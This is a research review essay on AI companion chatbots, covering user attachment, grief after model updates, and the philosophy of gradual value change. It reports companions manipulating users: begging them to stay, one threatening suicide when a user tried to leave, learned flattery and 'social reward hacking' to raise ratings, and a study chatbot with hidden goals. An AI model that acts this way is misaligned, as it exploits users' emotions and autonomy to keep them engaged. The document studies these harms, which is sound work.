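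Yuan and his colleagues also interviewed 18 current users of AI companions, whose accounts help to explain how one person's posts could become both more sociable and more lonely. One young woman was pleased that Replika had taught her to stop rushing into decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends, because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put human company first, but each time she ended up alone in bed, chatting with it.

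The researchers describe relationships with AI companions as moving from curiosity through growing reliance to a strong bond. They interviewed only people who were still using a companion, so they had little chance to hear about relationships that faded. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used companions for four months to five years, and found that use could grow, settle or stop.

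Some of the relationships began with practical tasks. One person created a character to help them learn a new job in healthcare, talked to it daily, moved on to other subjects and eventually started calling it a friend. Another first asked for a cookie recipe, and by the time of the interview was using Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT for emotional support. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stories from 13 people in close relationships with chatbots, most of which had lasted about a year or less. None had set out to find a romantic partner, and several had started with tasks such as job applications.

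Other people came to use AI less, stopped, or planned to stop. One person Eom and Renner interviewed talked to their companion less often, and much less sexually, after getting married. They were still fond of it and compared it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer" that they liked to check on. Another had used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to make sense of social situations, then deleted it when they realised they could now do this alone. "It was like a successful therapy," they said. A third was using Claude to get through a stressful period and intended to stop when it was over.

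These accounts show that long use doesn't always lead to deeper attachment, but they can't show how often each course occurs. Eom and Renner recruited entirely from Reddit forums about AI companions, which people who lost interest after six months are unlikely to read. Participants were also looking back, and their current views may have shaped what they remembered. The user who deleted the therapeutic chat may have learned all they could from it, or may have had an easier year and credited the chatbot.

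Some users say they approve of how they have changed. One of Lee's interviewees called the relationship with an AI the most healing they had ever had with anyone, and another said it had made them more sociable with humans. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people looking back over months. But several interviewees had histories of trauma or felt that nobody around them met their needs, so their relief may not be typical of users.

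### When a company changes the companion

When a company alters or shuts down an AI companion, the change affects many users at once and is outside their control, which makes it a natural experiment. Researchers can use it to study how people respond to losing a companion, but not how having one affected them.

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. ChatGPT users had a similar experience in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many found colder, and withdrew GPT-4o from most of them. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, then scheduled its shutdown for 13 February 2026 (The Decoder, *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant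 social events*).

De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard compared the two updates. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about the loss of an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

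Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas reports in a review of the research that those who described it as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for its return. His team also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things they liked, to test whether the reaction was more than a customer's disappointment. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, brand, car or game character, and the only thing they expected to mourn more was a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing Replika, so the mourning seems to involve something other than disappointment.

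The percentages are shares of posts, so they can rise even if no regular member's mood changes. If a forum gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative, and an update brings 40 extra angry posts from people who rarely write there, the negative share rises from 13% to 38% (53 of 140). This probably doesn't explain the whole rise on the Replika forum, but the figures alone can't rule it out. The two updates also differed in several ways, so the stronger reaction among Replika users doesn't prove that they were more attached. They had lost a specific kind of intimacy without notice.

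Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o movement for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Some users mourned GPT-4o as an irreplaceable companion, while others had relied on it for practical purposes or objected to losing the choice, so protest against an update is not always a sign of grief. Some users preferred the new model. One respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey said that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

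People may also notice changes that no announced update explains. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed a forum for people with AI partners and found that about 22% of the discussions of models were about a companion's personality drifting while the model version stayed the same. Companies may make small changes without announcing them, but users who fear losing a companion may also mistake an ordinary dull reply for a sign of loss.

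### How long the distress lasts

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 30 occasions on which a company changed, restricted or closed an AI companion. Nineteen of these had enough Reddit posts to measure users' response, with about 7.1 million posts in all. The researchers used posts from the 90 days before each event to predict what users would have written in the two weeks after it, had it not happened. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Alexa to account for outside events that might have changed the mood everywhere.

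When a typical disruption began, the odds that a post sounded anxious rose by about 10%, and the odds that it sounded suicidal rose by about 12%. If 2% of posts had sounded suicidal before, the share would rise to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal language was uncertain because its interval included zero. The odds of stressed language rose by about 6% and then appeared to fall by 0.4% a day. At that rate, the increase would have disappeared after about 15 days, just beyond the end of the study, but the decline was also uncertain.

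Disruptions that removed part of the relationship, such as a shutdown or a ban on romance, brought larger jumps in suicidal language (by 46% in the odds) and lonely language (by 35%) than those that only made the companion less convenient or less pleasant. Where the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to save their conversations, lonely language rose by a further 49%, but this further rise faded within about ten or eleven days. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate response, although Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss.

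These averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update, because Do and colleagues included only changes that cut off access to a companion altogether or that users had complained about in public. They also followed forums rather than individuals, and a forum can become calmer because its members feel better or because the most upset members have left.

Lee and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners, most of whom use ChatGPT. The forum's mood had been improving slightly before GPT-5 arrived, changed little when it did, and slowly worsened afterwards. Users may have felt the loss gradually, but they were also dealing with new safety restrictions that they said made their companions sound censored, so the decline may reflect a series of annoyances more than one lasting grief.

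Few of the relationships ended. Many users rebuilt their companions with written instructions and saved memories, or moved them to another company's model. Do and colleagues describe a similar response to the earlier closure of the companion app Soulmate. In Jaime Banks's study of 58 Soulmate users, many called the closure a death, literally or as a metaphor, and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Someone who succeeds may stop grieving quickly but remain just as attached.

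No study has measured the same users' grief for months after a loss, so we don't know how many recover within two weeks and how many take a year. Some people leave AI companions for good. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), one interviewee gave up on AI relationships after a companion "broke down" and they decided that no AI could keep meeting their needs. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. An update made the companion colder, and the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it entirely.

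### What grief says about approval

Distress at losing a companion shows that a person was attached to it in the everyday sense. It is still disputed whether this is attachment as psychologists define it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review found that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

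On either definition, grief doesn't show that a person is glad to have become attached. Suppose Ruth's companion shuts down and she cries for a week. She might think she has lost the best listener she ever had, or she might be appalled that a program could matter so much to her and wish she had called her sister instead. Her posts that week could look the same in both cases. We also can't tell how participants in the British trial felt about their sadness when their month of chats ended, since nobody asked them whether they approved of it.

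The #Keep4o campaign is better evidence of approval than grief is, because people argued in public that the model was worth keeping. But they already relied on it, and they might not have chosen that reliance in advance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the campaign was partly an effect of the product. That alone wouldn't make the users wrong, since people also defend old friends who have shaped them. To find out whether users approved, researchers would have to ask them directly, for instance whether they would start again or recommend doing the same to a friend.

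### People who quit

People who stop by choice often judge the change in themselves more harshly than those who lose a companion against their will. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of online posts led by Karen Shen, includes a post by someone who had just cancelled a subscription and removed every chatbot from their devices. In the researchers' paraphrase, it had started "very innocently" about a year earlier. Since then the writer had given up writing fan fiction because the chats took all their attention, had felt guilty throughout, and had wanted to stop long before they did.

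Another writer had turned to Character.AI to escape an isolating job. After leaving the job, they still could not stop using the chatbot, and kept deleting and reinstalling the app. Teenagers describe the same cycle in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, where one wrote that they had deleted the app "countless times" and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. In that study, 36 posts (11%) asked how to quit.

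Going back to a companion is poor evidence that someone approves of having one. Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed went back because they were lonely without their companion. Companions may also make leaving harder. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults, reports that companions coaxed users into staying, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

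*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of several online communities, found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. Choosing to stop seems to make the ending easier, but people who choose to leave may already be less attached or have someone else to turn to, which could explain the difference. Those who thought a company's change could be reversed tended to get stuck trying to repair their companion, and grief was most intense among people who saw their companion as very humanlike.

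Regret is probably more common in these posts than among former users as a whole, because people who drift away from a companion rarely post about it.

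## Whether accepting each step means accepting the result

The writer who cancelled a chatbot subscription after a year that began "very innocently" had chosen every chat. Whether the writer also agreed to what happened depends on whether agreeing means stepwise acceptance, which is accepting each small change as it comes, or endorsement of the end state, which is approving of the whole change after comparing the start with the end.

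### A tenth of a point a week

Suppose that every Sunday, Ruth answers ten questions about whether she would rather confide in a person or an AI, each on a scale from 1 (always a person) to 7 (always the AI). In January her average is 2.0. It then rises by 0.1 a week, the equivalent of moving one of her ten answers by one point. She reaches the midpoint of the scale in week 20, with the same small rise as in any other week. After 26 weeks her average has risen by 2.6 points, to 4.6.

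One week Ruth decides that a bad dream isn't worth a phone call. Another week she tells the chatbot about a medical test before she tells her sister. Each change seems trivial to her, and she doesn't mind any of them.

A researcher could ask Ruth about the whole change three times. In January, she would be dismayed to hear about it, because she thinks of her sister as the person she tells things to. In July, she is content, and says that the chatbot listens well and that her sister has enough to deal with. The researcher could then show her the January answers and the messages she used to send her sister, and ask again. She might be shocked at how much has gone, or she might decide that she used to rely on her sister too much.

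It helps Ruth to see both where she started and where she ended up, because in January she didn't know what confiding in an AI was like, and by July she has lost track of how much she has changed. But she still isn't neutral, because she judges the old messages by the preferences she has in July.

### How trivial steps add up

Ruth can accept every step and still reject the total change because she judges each step against the one before. Suppose that in any week she would accept a score up to half a point above her current one. In January her limit is 2.5. Her score reaches that after five weeks, but by then her limit has risen to 3.0. The limit stays half a point above her score until July, when her score is 2.1 points above her January limit, though it never exceeded the limit she had at the time.

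Steps that each seem sensible can lead to a bad result, even for someone whose preferences stay the same. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man attached to a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so taking the money always seems sensible. At setting 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to have the device switched off.

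The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000, so he can't work out where to stop by comparing neighbouring settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a range of problems, including self-destructive addiction, in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice seems to suit their concerns. Quinn advised the self-torturer to pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there.

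Some philosophers reply that the man must be making a mistake at some step. If 1,000 steps add up to agony, some of them must make him worse off by more than $10,000 is worth to him, even if he can't feel which ones. Ruth, too, may lose something real in a week when she notices no change.

In some ways the self-torturer is better off than Ruth. Once a week he can try all the settings, so he knows what 1,000 feels like before he gets there. He will also hate the pain as much at the end as at the beginning. Ruth can't try the result in advance, and the standard she would judge it by is also changing. She can go back, which he can't, but by then she may not want to.

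The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that ordinary decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but not those that transform the person who makes them, such as emigrating. As in her earlier essay *Opting*, she contrasted three ways people come to make such a change. People who opt face the decision knowingly, people who convert change dramatically, and people who drift make one small decision after another without ever facing the large one. Ruth drifted, because she never considered whether she wanted a chatbot to replace her sister as the person she confides in.

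Drifting into a decision can be reasonable. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, observe that people facing a transformative decision may delay, drift or break it into manageable pieces. Someone who moves in with a partner one drawer at a time may learn more about living together than they could by thinking about it. But this works only if they stop now and then to ask whether they like where they are heading.

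### When the later self approves

If Ruth is content in July, it seems arrogant to tell her that she shouldn't be. By then she has confided in the chatbot for half a year, something she could only imagine in January. People often come to love things they could not have appreciated beforehand. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) describes someone who prefers to remain childless, adopts anyway and then loves the child too much to want the old life back. If the earlier self could overrule the later one, nobody could learn to want anything new.

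The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply a test of this kind to nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. They consider a nudge legitimate if the people it steers would afterwards judge themselves better off. The main objection is that a nudge can change the values they judge by. Suppose a government nudges Pettigrew's childless person into adopting. The new parent will be glad, but most people would still say that the government should not have done it.

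Pettigrew also adapts a harder case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40, but if she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child rather than a different, healthier one, but that future gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

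Ruth's contentment has a similar weakness. It is evidence that her habit suits the person she has become, but if she had joined a choir in January, she could have been just as content by July confiding in another singer.

### When the process produces the approval

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. We can't judge the grapes by the fox's contentment, because he would have felt the same however sweet they were. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's desires, as when a runner with a bad knee teaches herself to enjoy swimming.

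Ruth moved to a town where she knew nobody. If she stopped wanting to confide in people because there were so few to confide in, she resembles the fox. Companions can also shape approval more directly. Using a warm chatbot made people in the British trial more interested in AI companionship, and many people prefer a chatbot that flatters them. A company whose product creates demand for itself can't treat that demand as independent evidence that its users are better off.

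The main objection to this argument is that it would discredit much of what people value. Friends and spouses also change each other by small steps. At 55, a woman who married a keen birdwatcher may love getting up at five to look at wading birds. Her younger self would have been appalled, nobody planned the change, and her marriage caused it. If this history made her approval of the change worthless, the same would be true of almost everyone's approval of what they have come to value.

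The woman could have stayed in bed without losing her husband, whereas the fox could not reach the grapes. Ruth is somewhere between them, since she has few friends nearby but did turn down a quiz night. The husband has also changed, and his own needs limit how far he will go along with his wife. A chatbot may adapt to Ruth, but it gives up nothing by doing so.

The influence also has a different source. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, an essay whose lead author also led the British trial, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that bring longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. A husband may flatter too, but an AI can learn to flatter from the ratings of millions of people. If users rate flattery highly, training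 on their ratings will produce it, even if nobody intends that.

None of these differences is absolute. A controlling husband may leave his wife few alternatives and give up nothing himself, while a companion that encouraged Ruth to ring her sister might be a better influence than he is. So the fact that a relationship produced someone's approval isn't enough reason to dismiss it. Whether to dismiss it depends on the kind of influence the relationship had.

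### Accepting how the change came about

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to that process. Their lack of resistance must not result from anything that kept them from reflecting, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

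The birdwatcher's wife passes Christman's test easily, because she can hear the whole story of how she came to love wading birds and laugh at it. Ruth might pass if she learned only that the chatbot was patient and she was tired after work. But if she learned that a company had tuned it to agree with her to keep her talking, she might feel cheated, even if she still enjoyed her evenings. The test therefore leaves room for people to grow in ways they didn't foresee, and it also explains what is wrong with manipulation.

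Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, came close to trying this with real users. For a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, a companion the researchers had built, without knowing that it had its own goals for the conversations. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed those goals, Day's strategies and the profile it had built of each person. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted by seeing how it worked. The study was small and did not test whether anyone's values had changed. But it suggests that people's approval of a companion can depend on whether they know how it works, so a survey of users who don't know may overstate how much they would approve if they did.

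The main objection to Christman's test is that a large enough change can also alter what people think of the methods that produced it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. When the new parent learns about this, they say they are glad, because otherwise they would not have their child. Christman could reply that subliminal messages bypass reflection, so the parent fails the test whatever they say now. That reply works less well for AI companions, because a chatbot doesn't have to prevent Ruth from reflecting if she never has a reason to.

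Asking Ruth what kind of person she wants to be doesn't settle the matter either, because that can change too. In January she wants to be someone who turns to her sister, but by July she may be happy to be someone who doesn't. Pettigrew points out that anyone who requires people to endorse their own desires must therefore say when they have to endorse them. An addict may meet the requirement if it only asks for approval at the time, while many loving parents will not meet it if they had to approve of their desires beforehand.

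### Weighing past and future selves

Pettigrew's own answer gives neither the earlier nor the later self the last word. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collective of selves who may value different things. Whoever is deciding now should act for the whole collective, using a weighted average:

value of a possible life = (weight of present self × its value to the present self) + (weight of future self × its value to the future self)

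The weights add up to 1. Pettigrew illustrates the method with two people who each give their present self a weight of three quarters. The table shows how much they value each life.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

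For the happy parent, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38. Staying childless is worth 12, because someone who never adopts keeps valuing that life as before. So adopting is the better choice, even though the person doesn't want to at first.

For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, and remaining childless is worth 120. But this person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so asking at both times would suggest that adopting was right. Asking only which life they prefer would not reveal that parenthood leaves them valuing both lives far less. Similarly, Ruth might want a companion in January and still want it in July, yet think less of her life as a whole. To learn whether she is better off, a researcher should therefore ask how good her life is, as well as whether she would rather keep the companion.

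The main objection is that the answer depends on how much weight people give each of their selves, which few have ever decided. Pettigrew thinks that people owe every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and may owe more to a self whom the decision will affect heavily. Beyond that, they may favour the selves they identify with. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The change in Ruth may look like a loss if she gives most of the weight to her January self, or a gain if she gives most of it to her July self.

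The method also favours intense feelings. With the weights above, the happy parent should adopt as long as the later self would value parenthood at more than 24. Pettigrew therefore concludes that the government may nudge this person into adopting, although he began by treating that nudge as illegitimate. By the same reasoning, the method could permit a companion that made its users adore it.

Pettigrew has a separate argument against some of these cases. He thinks that when people haven't decided how much weight to give their different selves, a government should not nudge them towards ends they would not have chosen for themselves. He suggests that the same may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. That might include a company whose chatbot someone confides in every night, though Pettigrew was not writing about AI.

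### Which preferences an AI should serve

Developers face a practical version of this problem when they train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how ordinary training can reward a system for changing its users. In their example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. If the AI's goal is to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, with each rating given by Bob as he is at the time, the first three add up to:

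−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

From the third step on, the AI earns higher ratings by influencing Bob than by leaving him alone, so nobody has to tell it to change him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that developers could set for an AI whose users' preferences may change, and find flaws in all of them. Five of the goals match answers discussed above.

| Whose preferences the AI serves | Main flaw |
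|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The AI gains by making users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the user comes to like the result |
| The user's at the start | A therapy chatbot might go on encouraging the unhealthy thoughts a user arrived with |
| Those the user would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve beyond that |
| Those of every self the user could become | The selves may disagree so much that the AI can do nothing |

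In the last of these, the AI may influence someone only if every possible self would find the result at least as good as having no AI. This would rule out Ruth's drift, because her January self objects, but it could also stop a chatbot from talking someone out of a prejudice they were attached to. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a simple solution, but they point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

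Kirk and colleagues argue that researchers who try to align AI with human goals usually assume that those goals are stable and that people form them independently of the AI. In a long relationship with an AI, both assumptions may be false. Kirk and colleagues therefore call for "socioaffective alignment", which means judging an AI partly by its continuing effect on its user's psychology and relationships. They also propose tools to help users notice patterns that they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them".

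Such a tool might show Ruth her January answers in week 10, when her score is 3.0 and she still holds most of the values she had in January. By July the same comparison may no longer trouble her. But whoever designs the reminder will influence her too, because the same scores could be described as "you confide in your sister less" or "you've found a new way to talk things through."

### Approval and regret in real conversations

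*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, provides evidence that approval can turn into regret. The researchers used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for signs of what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user letting Claude decide who is right in a quarrel.

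Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind. In some of these, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and Claude gave verdicts and wrote complete scripts. The AI's ratings are only rough. In tests, more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale.

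The researchers analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. But ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most showed no regret.

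The regretted messages are good evidence that people can accept a chatbot's help at the time and later reject the result. The contrast in ratings is weaker evidence. The researchers used expressions of regret to identify actions that went against users' values, so low ratings in that group are to be expected. They also did not follow users across conversations, so they can't say how many who gave a thumbs up later changed their minds. Some people may simply have liked getting a direct answer, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

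In the main sample, the researchers found signs of actual harm to users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to their actions in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted, but they could have detected one only if the user had recognised the distortion and said so in the same conversation. In July Ruth sees nothing wrong, so she wouldn't do that.

Sharma and colleagues expect small distortions to compound, much as people can "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades. But their definition is poorly suited to slow changes in values, because it compares what people do with the values they hold at the time. When Ruth tells the chatbot about her medical test instead of her sister, she may understand her situation perfectly and be acting on the values she holds in July, in which case she would not count as disempowered. To detect the change, the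 researchers would have to compare her choice with the values she held in January, so someone would have had to ask her about them then.

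## What the data can and cannot show about gradual change in values

Nobody seems to have tracked the values of companion users over a year. The longest randomised trials of companion use last about four weeks, and they mostly measure feelings and stated preferences. But some researchers asked the same questions every day or week, so their trials can show whether the changes they measured kept growing.

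### Which changes grow, hold or fade

Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones in Britain for four weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in the United States for three weeks. The table groups their results by how they changed over time. The British figures are in points out of 100.

| Course | Measure | Trial | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
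| Grows | Sadness when the chats ended | British | Rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the last week |
| Grows | Feeling understood by the chatbot | American | Rose in both groups, faster with the sycophantic chatbot |
| Grows | Extra comfort in sharing personal thoughts among people assigned emotional topics | British | 4.2 points in week 1, 9.3 in week 4 |
| Appears early and holds | Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | British | Warm versions 14.5 points higher, with no clear change after the first week |
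| Appears early and holds | Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | American | Weakened early with the sycophantic chatbot and stayed weaker |
| Fades | Extra appeal of a warm chatbot | British | 11 points in the first session, 4 in the twentieth |
| Fades | Lift in mood after a chat with a warm chatbot | British | Shrank by about 0.12 points a session |

The measures that increased all concern the bond with the chatbot, and two of those increases are uncertain because sadness rose mainly when people were about to lose access, and people in the British trial felt less understood as the weeks went by. The changes closest to values, in how people see AI and whom they would ask for advice, came early and then levelled off. The effect over a year therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of one month by twelve.

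A preference that stops changing can still do cumulative harm. Suppose that in her first week with a chatbot, Ruth comes to like its advice enough to skip one in five of her weekly calls to her sister. Even if her preference never changes again, she will have missed about ten calls by the end of the year, and her sister may have stopped expecting them.

People may need repeated contact with an AI before their beliefs change. After a month, people who had used the warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. But Kirk and colleagues asked about this only at the end, so they can't tell whether the belief grew steadily.

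The same gap affects a result from the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of participants who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. Almost all of the change came from people assigned personal or open-ended conversations.

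*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), from the same group, calls this path dependence. On this account, each experience of an AI's empathy raises people's opinion of what AI can offer, so they turn to it more readily next time. Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that people's choices lead them "progressively" away from human connection. But the researchers asked about preferences only at the start and end of the month, so preferences could have jumped in the first few days.

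The groups also differed before the chats, when 31.6% of those assigned personal topics would choose an AI, compared with 20.2% of those assigned impersonal ones. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in groups of this size. The analysis adjusted for starting preferences, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with five-minute conversations. Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. Judging from the group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI beforehand. Talking to the AI hardly changed people's overall preference, while talking to a stranger moved many towards choosing a person. If a single conversation can have that effect, a preference for AI may be easier to reverse than "path dependence" suggests.

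### How researchers have measured values

The main trials and panel studies of companion users do not report using a value inventory, a questionnaire about how much various goals matter to a person. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used one, but to study brief conversations about other people's problems.

In one study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a standard inventory of 19 values after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Even so, people who had chatted put more weight on personal interests, relative to other people and social obligations, than those who had only read (d between 0.37 and 0.51).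 By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

A values inventory can detect an AI's influence, but if people fill it in right after a chat, it may pick up a temporary change in emphasis. Rahman and colleagues note that a person's broader ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years. To measure that ranking in companion users, researchers would need to survey them several times, on days when they hadn't just been chatting.

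*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a longer-lasting effect with a chatbot designed to persuade. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average harsh rating had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 who had also given mild ratings, the average mild rating had risen from 3.2 to 4.7.

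Despite its title, the study measured judgements of particular acts, which can change without any change in the values behind them. The shift in ratings might also be a statistical effect, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give one closer to the middle the second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Ratings of acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same, but they already averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this statistical explanation.

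Researchers have seldom asked users whether they approve of how they have changed overall. At the end of the British trial, participants said whether their relationship with the AI had changed and whether they had become more or less likely to seek AI companionship. Someone who answered "much more likely" could have been pleased or dismayed by that. Some people in interview studies did say whether they approved, but they were judging in hindsight, without a record of what they had wanted at the start.

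A single survey of experienced users doesn't fill this gap. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed answers from 467 people whose relationships with their companions had lasted 19 months on average. It sorted these relationships into five types, from practical to intimate, but couldn't show how people came to have one type rather than another.

### When people's standards change too

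People can also give the same answer twice and mean different things by it. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces this idea to research on organisations from 1976, and its name to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues. They studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's team suspected that the participants' standards for what counts as dogmatic had changed, and called this response shift.

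*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three forms of response shift, all of which could affect Ruth's answers. In January she might call herself lonely after two evenings alone, but by December only after a week (recalibration). When she rates her social life, she might give more weight to feeling understood and less to seeing people (reprioritisation). Or she might start to count the chatbot as a friend (reconceptualisation). Health researchers usually treat such shifts as a source of error, but researchers studying values are partly looking for changes in what matters to Ruth.

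Howard's team proposed a remedy, the then-test. Straight after the final survey, people rate their starting point again, as they see it now. The recorded change then splits into two parts:

final score − original score = (final score − re-rated start) + (re-rated start − original score)

Suppose Ruth rates the support she gets from other people as 4 out of 7 in January and again in December. In December she also looks back and rates January as a 6. An ordinary survey would show no change. The then-test, which compares her December rating with her retrospective one, suggests that she lost two points of support (4 − 6 = −2) and that lowering her standards by two points (6 − 4 = +2) hid the loss.

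Correcting the first rating in hindsight can also make a change look smaller. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain as 8 before treatment and 5 after it, then decides that the 8 should have been a 6. The correction reduces the measured improvement from 3 points to 1.

The then-test assumes that people apply the same standard to both ratings and remember their starting point accurately. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* reports interviews with patients that supported neither assumption. Patients often described their original condition differently the second time, or thought of a different period. People who believe they have changed may also exaggerate the difference. *Assessment of two different types of bias* reports that this exaggeration was small among medical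 students. It could be larger in someone who regrets a year spent with a chatbot and remembers the year before as full of friends. Old messages and call records would help check such memories.

Even if Ruth remembered January perfectly, in the then-test she would rate it by her December standards. Her rating can't show how she would have judged December by the standards she held in January, so someone has to record those standards in January.

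### Who drops out

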